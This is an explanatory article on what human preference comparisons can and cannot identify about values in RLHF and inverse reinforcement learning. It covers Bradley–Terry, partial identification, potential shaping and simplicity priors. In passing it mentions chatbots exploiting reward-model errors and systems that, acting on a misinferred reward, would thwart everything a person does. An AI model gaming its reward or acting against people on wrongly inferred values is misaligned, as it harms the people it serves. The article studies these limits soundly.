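# What preference data can identify about human values: bounds and priors

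## What does it mean for data to identify a value?

Preference data record which of two options a person says is better. The options are often two chatbot answers to the same question. AI developers collect many of these choices and use them to estimate a reward function, which assigns each response a number meant to represent how much a person values it. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

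Even unlimited data about choices cannot fully identify values, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. Economists and statisticians have studied problems of this form, under the name identification, since at least the 1930s. They disagree about what an analyst should do when the data leave several possibilities open. Some report every possibility that remains. Others add a prior belief about which possibilities are likelier and report the resulting probability distribution or its average.

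### From comparisons to rewards

Developers ask people, called annotators, to compare responses because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. The comparison itself records only which answer the user preferred, not why or how strongly.

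To get from many such records to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, through a logistic curve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Anyone who knows the chance $p$ of choosing A can run the formula backwards:

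$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If annotators choose A 60% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2.

Nobody does this pair by pair, since most pairs get very few labels. Developers fit a reward model instead, typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They adjust its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The chatbot then trains against the fitted reward $r$. In the standard version, developers look for the policy $\pi$ (the chatbot's rule for producing responses) that maximises

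$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. Without the penalty the chatbot tends to find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Rewards of 0.41 and 0 predict a 60% majority for A, and so do rewards of 100.41 and 100. Developers can rule out such shifts by convention. For example, *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) requires the average reward over a reference set to equal zero. This makes the rewards unique but adds no information. The convention doesn't affect which answer to a prompt ranks best, because adding a constant to every reward preserves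 their order. However, the annotator's choices can't show whether they thought either answer was any good.

Developers still use preference data widely in 2026, but now alongside other signals. Where a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or a coding test, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Annotators may grade a pair of responses on a scale with as many as eight points, but almost all developers reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

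Some of these "preferences" do not come from human annotators. *RightDiff* (2026) trains reward models on about 109,000 pairs from public collections. In one collection, professional annotators wrote their reasons for each pair. In another, the makers planted bugs in working programs and counted the correct version as preferred. Other developers have a language model judge the pairs. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the resulting reward then reflects whatever did the labelling rather than a sample of people. The limits of inference from comparisons apply in all these cases, but the values being inferred are directly human ones only when people label the pairs.

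### What more data can and cannot fix

Suppose the true chance of choosing A is 60%, and an analyst has 100 independent comparisons of A with B. A conventional 95% interval for the reward difference then runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, which barely establishes that A is better. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval shrinks to about 0.37 to 0.45. More data reduce this sampling error, but they provide no information about the level of the two rewards, such as whether A is worth 0.41 or 100.41.

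In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed setting sampling error aside by imagining that the analyst knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which cannot be learned exactly from a finite sample. Whatever the analyst still cannot work out is a failure of identification, one of "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

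Koopmans's main example is a market. An economist observes only the price and quantity of a good in each period, while supply and demand both shift for unseen reasons. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations. The prankster combines two-thirds of the demand equation with one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. He then combines two-fifths of the demand equation with three-fifths of the supply equation and presents that as the supply equation. Suppose a price rise of one unit actually cuts demand by one unit and raises supply by one. In the prankster's equations, the same rise cuts demand by only a third of a unit and raises supply by only a fifth. Both of his curves still slope the right way, and every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies his, so no statistician could show that his are false,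 however many periods were observed.

An assumption can make the demand curve identifiable. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but does not appear in the demand equation, any mixture of the two equations would include rainfall, so the economist can rule it out as the demand equation. The supply curve remains unidentified. Whether data identify something therefore depends on the assumptions as well as the data, and an error in either can make the conclusion wrong. The figure of 0.41 also depends on an assumption, the logistic curve. With a standard normal curve, the same 60% would imply a difference of about 0.25.

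A year later, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the definition of identifiability that the field still uses. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. The true market and the prankster's are equivalent, and when all the data are comparisons, so are two reward functions that differ by a constant. A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in every hypothesis equivalent to the true one.

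The identified set of a quantity is the set of all values that remain possible given unlimited data and the stated assumptions. (Papers on reward learning often call it the "feasible set".) If the set holds one value, the quantity is point-identified, as the reward difference is under Bradley–Terry. If the set holds every value that was possible before seeing the data, as it does for the level of a reward, the data provide no information about the quantity. The quantity is partially identified if the data exclude some values and leave several. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter for most of the twentieth century. Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, did much of the work that changed this.

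### Two analysts and a sum

Suppose an annotator's reward for an answer is the sum of two non-negative values, $a$ for accuracy and $b$ for friendliness. Every comparison in the dataset is between an answer that is both accurate and friendly and one that is neither. An analyst with unlimited comparisons of this kind learns only that $a + b = 10$, in some unit.

The first analyst reports the identified set, in which accuracy is worth between 0 and 10. This range depends on the assumption that neither value is negative, without which there would be no limits. The two values must also sum to 10, so if someone later established that accuracy was worth 3, friendliness would have to be worth 7. A reader willing to assume that each quality is worth at least 2 can narrow the range to between 2 and 8, and can see exactly which assumption narrowed it.

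The second analyst is a Bayesian and starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values held before seeing the data. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior. Suppose this analyst's prior treats $a$ and $b$ as independent and gives both the same exponential distribution, in which small values are more likely than large ones. Once the analyst learns that the total is 10, every way of splitting it is equally probable. The posterior mean for accuracy is 5, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 9.75.

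A second Bayesian expects friendliness to count for about twice as much as accuracy, and uses exponential priors with means of 2 for friendliness and 1 for accuracy. From the same data, this analyst gets a posterior mean for accuracy of about 1.9. The first Bayesian assigns a 50% probability to accuracy counting for more than friendliness, while the second assigns about 8%.

More comparisons of the same kind will never resolve the two Bayesians' disagreement. Observationally equivalent hypotheses have the same likelihood by definition, so Bayes's rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If an analyst initially thinks one split is three times as probable as another, the ratio is still three to one after a million comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point for human comparisons. Neither a prior, nor a larger reward model, nor more of the same labels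 can recover the reward on its own, because the likelihood is the same for all equivalent explanations. The data never change the conditional prior, which is the part of the prior that distributes probability among the members of the identified set.

A different comparison would settle the dispute. If people choose between an accurate but curt answer and a friendly but wrong one, their choices identify $a - b$ under Bradley–Terry, which together with the sum determines both values. Developers should collect such comparisons where they can. The argument over bounds and priors applies only where they cannot or have not.

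### Two lineages

Researchers derived bounds long before there was a theory of them. Manski traces the practice to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 bounded the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable was measured with error. Systematic work began with *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989), which dealt with surveys that lose some of their respondents. In one example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis and could find only 64 of them six months later. Without assuming anything about the missing men, Manski put the share of all 106 who had found a home between 20% and 59%. In the working paper behind the article, Manski (1988) suggested that a "historical fixation" on point identification had kept econometricians from seeing that such results were useful. By the 2000s, partial identification was a regular branch of econometrics.

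Bayesian methods yield an answer whether or not the data identify anything. According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, Bayesians argued at length over whether identification was a matter of the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. Poirier (1998) explained in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that the analysis always goes through with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities sum to one, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because on some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical. The first Bayesian above is an example. Before seeing any data, this analyst considered every share of the total, from none to all of it, equally likely to belong to accuracy, and the data did not change that belief. The data supplied only the total of 10, which the analyst combined with the prior on the shares to get the mean of 5.

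Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) explicitly apply the first tradition to reward learning in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They note that researchers in the field had commonly added assumptions until only one reward function fitted the data. Citing Manski, they instead describe the ambiguity by working out which reward functions fit each kind of data. They add that the ambiguity is often harmless, since the same behaviour may be optimal under all the reward functions that fit.

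When the comparisons don't identify a value and this matters, the analyst has to decide whether it is more honest to report the whole range of what remains possible or a distribution over it that rests on their own beliefs. Manski argues that scientists who want people to trust what they say they know should also state what they don't know. A reader who sees only "accuracy: 5" cannot tell that the number is partly measured and partly the analyst's opinion. A Bayesian can answer that an analyst who has good reason to think accuracy matters little, but reports only the range from 0 to 10, also withholds relevant knowledge, and that whoever trains the chatbot must still give accuracy some weight. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that "scientific honesty demands" assumptions based on prior knowledge of the subject and never on the wish for an answer. Both sides could accept this standard and still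 disagree over whether anyone's beliefs about the split between $a$ and $b$ amount to knowledge.

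## Which reward functions can comparisons not tell apart?

Preference data would leave values partly ambiguous even if annotators never disagreed and never erred in unexpected ways. Suppose one person makes every comparison, follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and never stops answering, so the analyst knows the exact chance of each choice. The remaining ambiguity depends on whether the person compares answers to a prompt, sequences of actions or gambles.

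### Answers to a prompt

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any comparison. If the person compares only answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the proposition that, for any function $c$ of the prompt $x$, the reward functions $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + c(x)$ give every such comparison the same probability. A dataset of these comparisons with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 constants undetermined, one per prompt, rather than a single constant.

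These shifts can reverse the order of rewards across prompts. Rawat gives an example in which the prompt is an engine's mileage and the two answers are to keep or replace the engine. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the true reward for replacing it is −0.5 at either. Rawat then recovers the rewards using the formula behind direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The recovered gap between keeping and replacing is correct at both mileages (1.5 and 0.7), but the recovered reward for keeping is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses their true order.

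This does no harm when a developer only wants the chatbot to choose well among answers to a given prompt. Under the penalised objective that developers use, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Adding $c(x)$ multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The added term does matter if the developer compares scores across prompts, for example to find which requests the chatbot handles worst.

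Comparisons also fix reward differences only between responses that they link. Suppose the person compares A with B, and C with D, and nothing else. The data fix $r(A) - r(B)$ and $r(C) - r(D)$, but A could be far better or far worse than C. If the person also compares B with C, the analyst can work out every difference, including the one between A and D, which the person never compared directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected. A chain must lead from any response to any other, and each response in the chain must have beaten the next at least once. Under Bradley–Terry, the worse response always has some chance of winning, so with unlimited data any chain of compared pairs is enough to link two responses.

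Real datasets rarely contain the same response twice, so a reward model has to link responses through shared features. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify the weights only in directions that change reward differences. For example, if both responses in every pair have the same length, the data do not identify the weight on length. The reward model will still score responses of any length, but the part of the score that depends on length comes from the network's design and initialization. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs similarly gives no basis for saying that a particular poem is better than a particular program.

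The scale of the rewards is also open unless the analyst knows how noisy the person's choices are. With a noise parameter $\beta$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A high $\beta$ means choices follow the rewards closely, and a $\beta$ near zero means they are almost random. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward difference. If a person chooses A 60% of the time, this product is 0.41. The person could be fairly careful ($\beta = 1$) and like A better by 0.41, or careless ($\beta = 0.1$) and like it better by 4.1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the standard practice of setting the noise level to one and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

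The scale of the reward does not affect which answer is best. It matters when a developer adds the reward to something measured in other units, such as the cost of computation, because the assumed noise level then determines how much weight the reward gets relative to the other quantity. The penalty for drifting from the reference policy is an example, because doubling every reward changes the best policy in the same way as halving $\tau$.

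### Tasks with several steps

A coding agent may edit files, run tests and edit again before anyone judges its work. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a next state $s'$ with some probability and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A whole sequence of steps is a trajectory, and its return is

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

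where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The model assumes that a person who compares two trajectories compares their returns.

Because only the total counts, reward can move from one step to another without any change in the return. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does this systematically. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, with zero for any state that ends the episode, and defines a new reward function:

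$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, so $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$.

In a task with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent goes from the start through either state a or state b, and then the episode ends. Path a gives a reward of 1 and then 0, for a return of 1. Path b gives 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. Suppose we shape the rewards with a potential of −10 at state a and zero at every other state. The reward for the step into a becomes $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$, and the reward for the step out of a becomes $0 - (-10) = 10$. The return of path a is still $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, and path b is unchanged. Under both the original and the shaped reward function, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks path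 a about 52.5% of the time. No number of comparisons between the two paths could show whether reaching a is mildly good or very bad with a large reward afterwards.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity in the reward function each kind of comparison leaves, assuming the analyst knows the discount factor and, where choices are noisy, the noise level. A fragment here is any finite stretch of a trajectory.

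| What the person compares | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise (Theorem 3.8) | Nothing |
| Whole trajectories, with noise (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
| Fragments, without noise (Theorem 3.10) | The scale, and in some environments much more |
| Whole trajectories, without noise (Theorem 3.11) | At least the scale and the same potential shaping |
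| Lotteries over whole trajectories (Theorem 3.12) | The scale and the same potential shaping |

Comparisons also never constrain the rewards for steps that cannot occur. If the person compares only whole trajectories, the rewards for steps that the agent cannot reach from any starting state are unconstrained too.

Noisy comparisons of fragments identify so much because a fragment may be empty, with a return of zero. If a person compares a single step with the empty fragment, the difference in return that the analyst infers from the choices is the step's reward. In the two-path task, a person with $\beta = 1$ would choose the step into a over nothing 73% of the time under the original rewards, and about once in 3,000 times under the shaped ones. It is less clear how an annotator would interpret a choice between a step and nothing. If the comparisons instead involve clips of equal length,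 adding 1 to every reward raises every clip's return by the same amount, so the data can't be used to identify the constant. The constant matters if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, since adding it may make the agent prolong an episode it would otherwise finish quickly. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact effect of limits on clip length to future work.

By comparing whole trajectories with a fixed reference trajectory, the analyst can learn every return up to a common constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that reward functions whose returns differ only by a constant are related by potential shaping. The potential must be equal at all starting states because the person also compares trajectories that start in different places. In language-model data, annotators usually compare only answers to the same prompt. If the prompt is the starting state, the potential can therefore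 differ between prompts, and a potential of $-c(x)$ adds exactly $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer. The free function of the prompt is thus a simple case of potential shaping.

### Why noisy choices reveal more

A person who always chooses the option with the higher return reveals only the order of the returns. In the two-path task, such a person picks path a every time, whether its return is higher by 0.1 or by 100. A person who chooses noisily picks it 52.5% of the time if its return is higher by 0.1 and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The size of the gap can therefore be inferred from how often the person picks the path with the lower return.

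How much the preference order alone determines about the reward function depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give two extreme cases. In one, a single state offers two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the smaller reward twice gives the same return as taking the larger one once, and this tie fixes the ratio between them, leaving only the scale free. In the other, a single step gives a positive reward and every later step gives zero, so any positive number for that step fits the person's choices. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, they prove only that the scale and potential shaping remain free, and they note that some environments leave further ambiguity.

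Lotteries can measure gaps in value even when choices have no noise. Suppose the two-path task also has a third path worth 0, and the person is indifferent between path b for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of path a and a 10% chance of the third path. Then the value of b is nine-tenths of the way from the third path's value to a's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such choices determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Skalse and colleagues translate this result to rewards, where the freedom to choose a zero point corresponds to potential shaping and the freedom to choose a unit corresponds to scaling.

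The additional information comes from assuming that errors become rarer as the gap grows, following a known logistic curve, so it isn't a reason for developers to look for careless annotators. Skalse and colleagues say that their results for noisy comparisons rely "very heavily" on this structure and on infinite data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gap.

### When the ambiguity matters

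An analyst who reported bounds on the reward for the step into state a would have to report every real number, because some potential produces each of them. Yet the gap between the two paths is exactly 0.1. So whether the ambiguity matters depends on what someone wants to use the reward function for. Skalse and colleagues propose a test, which is to take every reward function that fits the data and compute the desired result from each. If the answers all agree, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. In symbols, let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the result that the analyst needs. The data are sufficient if

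$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions.

The two-path task passes this test if the agent will act in the environment where the person made the comparisons. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount there, so all the reward functions that fit the comparisons rank policies the same way. The task fails if, in deployment, the episode ends when the agent reaches state a, because the shaping only cancels out after the second step. Path a is then worth 1 under the original rewards and −8 under the shaped ones, while path b is still worth 0.9 under both, so the original rewards favour a and the shaped ones favour b.

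Noiseless comparisons can fail to determine an optimal policy even in a fixed environment. Suppose a risky action leads with equal chance to a trajectory worth 10 or one worth 0, and a safe action leads to a third trajectory. The risky action is better if the third trajectory is worth 4 and worse if it is worth 6, but the order of the three trajectories is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons always suffice for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

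The numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether comparisons can tell them apart. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank every pair of policies the same way, or be arbitrarily close and rank every pair in opposite ways. For example, the original and shaped rewards for path a differ by 9 on one step and 10 on the next, yet both put a ahead of b by 0.1.

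### Learning from actions

Data on people's actions leave the same ambiguity. In inverse reinforcement learning, AI researchers infer a reward function from the actions of an expert, such as a skilled driver. In dynamic discrete choice, economists infer one from decisions that people make over time, such as when to replace a bus engine. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the standard versions of the two are the same model. Economists attribute the randomness in behaviour to passing influences that the analyst cannot see, while AI researchers suppose that the person gets a bonus for varying their actions. In both, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

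An action shows how attractive an option is overall, but not how much of the attraction is immediate. Kang sets out a theorem that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics and Cao and colleagues (2021) in machine learning. If rewards depend on the state and action, two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same behaviour if and only if, for some potential $\Phi$,

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

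This is potential shaping again, averaged over the states that may come next.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities is itself a reward function that explains the behaviour, so finding one member of this identified set takes almost no calculation. In the two-path task, this function pays ln 0.525, or −0.64, for the step into a, −0.74 for the step into b, and nothing afterwards. These rewards are very different from the original ones, but the difference in return between the two paths is still 0.1. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward function that fits, as long as the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states do not change.

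Reward functions that fit the data also make the same predictions about some new situations. If an online platform removes an option, or a hospital narrows its list of treatments, they all predict the same new behaviour. Their predictions generally differ if the discount factor or the consequences of actions change. In the two-path task, they all predict the same behaviour if path a closes, but their predictions differ if the episode ends at a.

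Economists often need the predictions that data alone can't settle. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of the Danish car market and used it to predict what would happen if Denmark lowered its tax on new cars and raised its tax on petrol. The tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world, and there was little past variation in it to learn from. The prediction therefore depended on the preferences the model recovered and on the assumptions used to recover them.

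A common assumption is that one "anchor" action in each state has zero reward. Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards, and calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit the behaviour the model can represent. But predictions can still depend on it. Suppose an analyst of the two-path task sets the reward for the step into b and the rewards for both final steps to zero. The choice probabilities then imply a reward of 0.1 for the step into a. If the episode will end at a, this analyst predicts that a is better. If the person's true rewards were −8 and 10, the prediction would be wrong, and the analyst could not have discovered this by observing the original task.

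For this reason, some econometricians now ask directly which predictions the data identify. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) describes growing interest in this question, after earlier work mainly asked whether the data identify the model's parameters. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), researchers have also bounded such predictions, without identifying the rewards themselves, by assuming that the rewards satisfy certain equalities and inequalities. For example, an analyst might be unwilling to assume that an action is worth exactly zero but willing to assume that it is worth no more than some other action.

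The discount factor is also unknown. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* cites a 1994 result by Rust that behaviour does not identify it without further restrictions. In the two-path task, the gap of 0.1 could come from a person who values the two payments equally and has a discount factor of 0.9, or from a more patient person who has a discount factor of 0.99 and values the payment on path a at 1.09.

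### Using rewards in a new environment

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 is a stronger negative result about transfer. It applies when rewards depend on the next state and the data reveal only each action's average reward. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal chance and has an average reward of 1. The reward could be 1 in either case, or 11 for sun and −9 for rain, or −9 for sun and 11 for rain. If sun becomes 90% likely in deployment, the averages become 1, 9 and −7 respectively. Any other average is also possible, because the training data give only one equation for two unknown rewards. The theorem covers all actions at once. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose next-state probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the training data and produces those averages in deployment.

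Even a tiny change in the probabilities can change the average reward by a large amount, but only if rewards can be enormous. If the chance of sun rises from 50% to 51%, the average rises from 1 to 9 only if the rewards are 401 for sun and −399 for rain. An analyst who assumes that every reward lies between −10 and 10 can conclude that the new average is between 0.82 and 1.18. The theorem therefore shows that the data alone guarantee nothing about the new average, but it doesn't show that every small change in the environment is dangerous.

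The result also depends on what counts as a reward function. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it cannot be redistributed between sun and rain, so this ambiguity disappears. Skalse and colleagues caution that this assumption may be false. The assumption also does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping in general. In the two-path task, each action leads to a single next state, so the shaped rewards can depend on the state and action alone, and the prediction for the shortened episode still fails.

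Theorem 4.2 applies to people's observed actions and to anything else an analyst could calculate from the $Q$ values. It does not cover noisy comparisons of trajectories, because a person who sees each outcome can judge sun and rain separately. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the obstacles to transfer are potential shaping and rewards on steps that never occurred in training. If deployment leads mostly to new states, the predictions depend largely on the learning algorithm's assumptions about those states.

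### Combining several environments

Data from several environments can narrow the identified set if the environments differ at a state whose potential is still free. Suppose the person also compares the two paths in a version of the task where the episode ends at a. They would choose path a 52.5% of the time under the original rewards, as before, but only about once in 7,000 times under the shaped rewards. Data from the two versions together fix the reward for the step out of a, so the potential at a is no longer free. The potential at b is still free because b is the same in both versions.

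Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each source rules out reward functions that the other allows. They find that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and recommend collecting data from several, as Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues did for demonstrations. Some ambiguity can remain however many environments are used. If every episode runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to all rewards raises every return by 10 in every environment, so comparisons of returns cannot reveal the change.

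When only one environment is available, researchers have tried to get a transferable reward by restricting its form. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang finds that the split recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the expert's data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. The first condition would exclude both the original and the shaped rewards of the two-path task, because in each the reward for the first step depends on which way the agent goes.

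## What if we do not know how choices relate to values?

The results so far assume that the analyst knows the rule that turns rewards into choices. In practice nobody does, and people depart from Bradley–Terry in systematic ways. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2004 that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Someone might pay more for a chocolate because they value its taste or because an irrelevant number biased them, and an analyst who sees only the payments has to decide which before inferring what that person values.

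### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the rule itself as unknown. They call it a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and outputs a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. It contains all of the person's good reasoning, biases and mistakes. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that an AI system already knows the whole policy, including how the person would act in situations that never arise. The system then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

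$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The identified set therefore contains every reward function. Data from new environments do not help here, because the observed policy already specifies what the person would do in all of them. Such data can remove some of the ambiguity when the rule relating choices to values is known.

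Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both explain the call. A friend could probably tell which is right by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but would be relying on assumptions about how people like Alice think.

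An AI system that acts on the wrong reward function could do great harm. Regret under $R$ is the difference between the best possible return and the return that a policy actually achieves. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on it for agents that see a distorted version of their true reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to planners. Whatever policy $\pi$ the system follows,

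$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The reason is that if $R$ is possible, so is $-R$. Suppose $R$ is the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, which earn 10 and −10. A policy that earns 6 has a regret of 4 under $R$. Under $-R$, the best policy earns 10 and this one earns −6, so its regret is 16. Any policy's two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. A policy that earns 0 has a regret of 10 under both reward functions, and no policy can guarantee a smaller regret.

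This bound covers the worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones, so it doesn't show that a system is likely to do that badly. Everitt and colleagues take it as a reason to state precisely how the observed reward relates to the true one.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists commonly deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a habit that Manski criticises in its own right. A Bayesian can build this preference into a prior. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and a simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a prior still favours absurd explanations of human behaviour. They give three, which they call degenerate:

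- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The last of these describes a perfect anti-optimiser, who always makes the worst possible choice. A system that accepted this explanation would try to prevent everything the person does, while one that accepted the second explanation would preserve all the person's habits, including their mistakes.

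All three have short descriptions. Given any planner and reward function that produce the behaviour, a program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into a degenerate explanation. If the simplest explanation takes $K$ bits, each degenerate one takes at most $K + c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of those lines.

This alone does not show that the prior favours the degenerate explanations. If $c$ is 20 bits, the prior could still make the simplest explanation a million times as probable as any of them. For the argument to work, the explanation that people would accept as reasonable must also be much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this informally. A reasonable explanation implies how far each of a person's actions falls short of what would serve them best,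 which is a lot of numerical information about bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In Miller (1984), Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an explanation contains information about the person giving it as well as the person whose behaviour it explains. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method of separating wants from errors without finding one.

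The reasonable explanation may still be the simplest. Human behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it must be long. If people pursue goals using certain shortcuts, the shortest such program might contain those goals and shortcuts, and the degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer. This depends on whether the information about bias can be worked out easily from the behaviour. The failure to find a method is some evidence that it can't, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is not proof.

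The conclusion also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they need have short programs. They leave the meaning of "short" to intuition and call their results "semi-formal". A NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that it assumed the reasonable explanation was complex and put no upper limit on the constant. The reviewer found their reply on the first point convincing and raised the paper's score,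 but still thought the regret theorem added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues.

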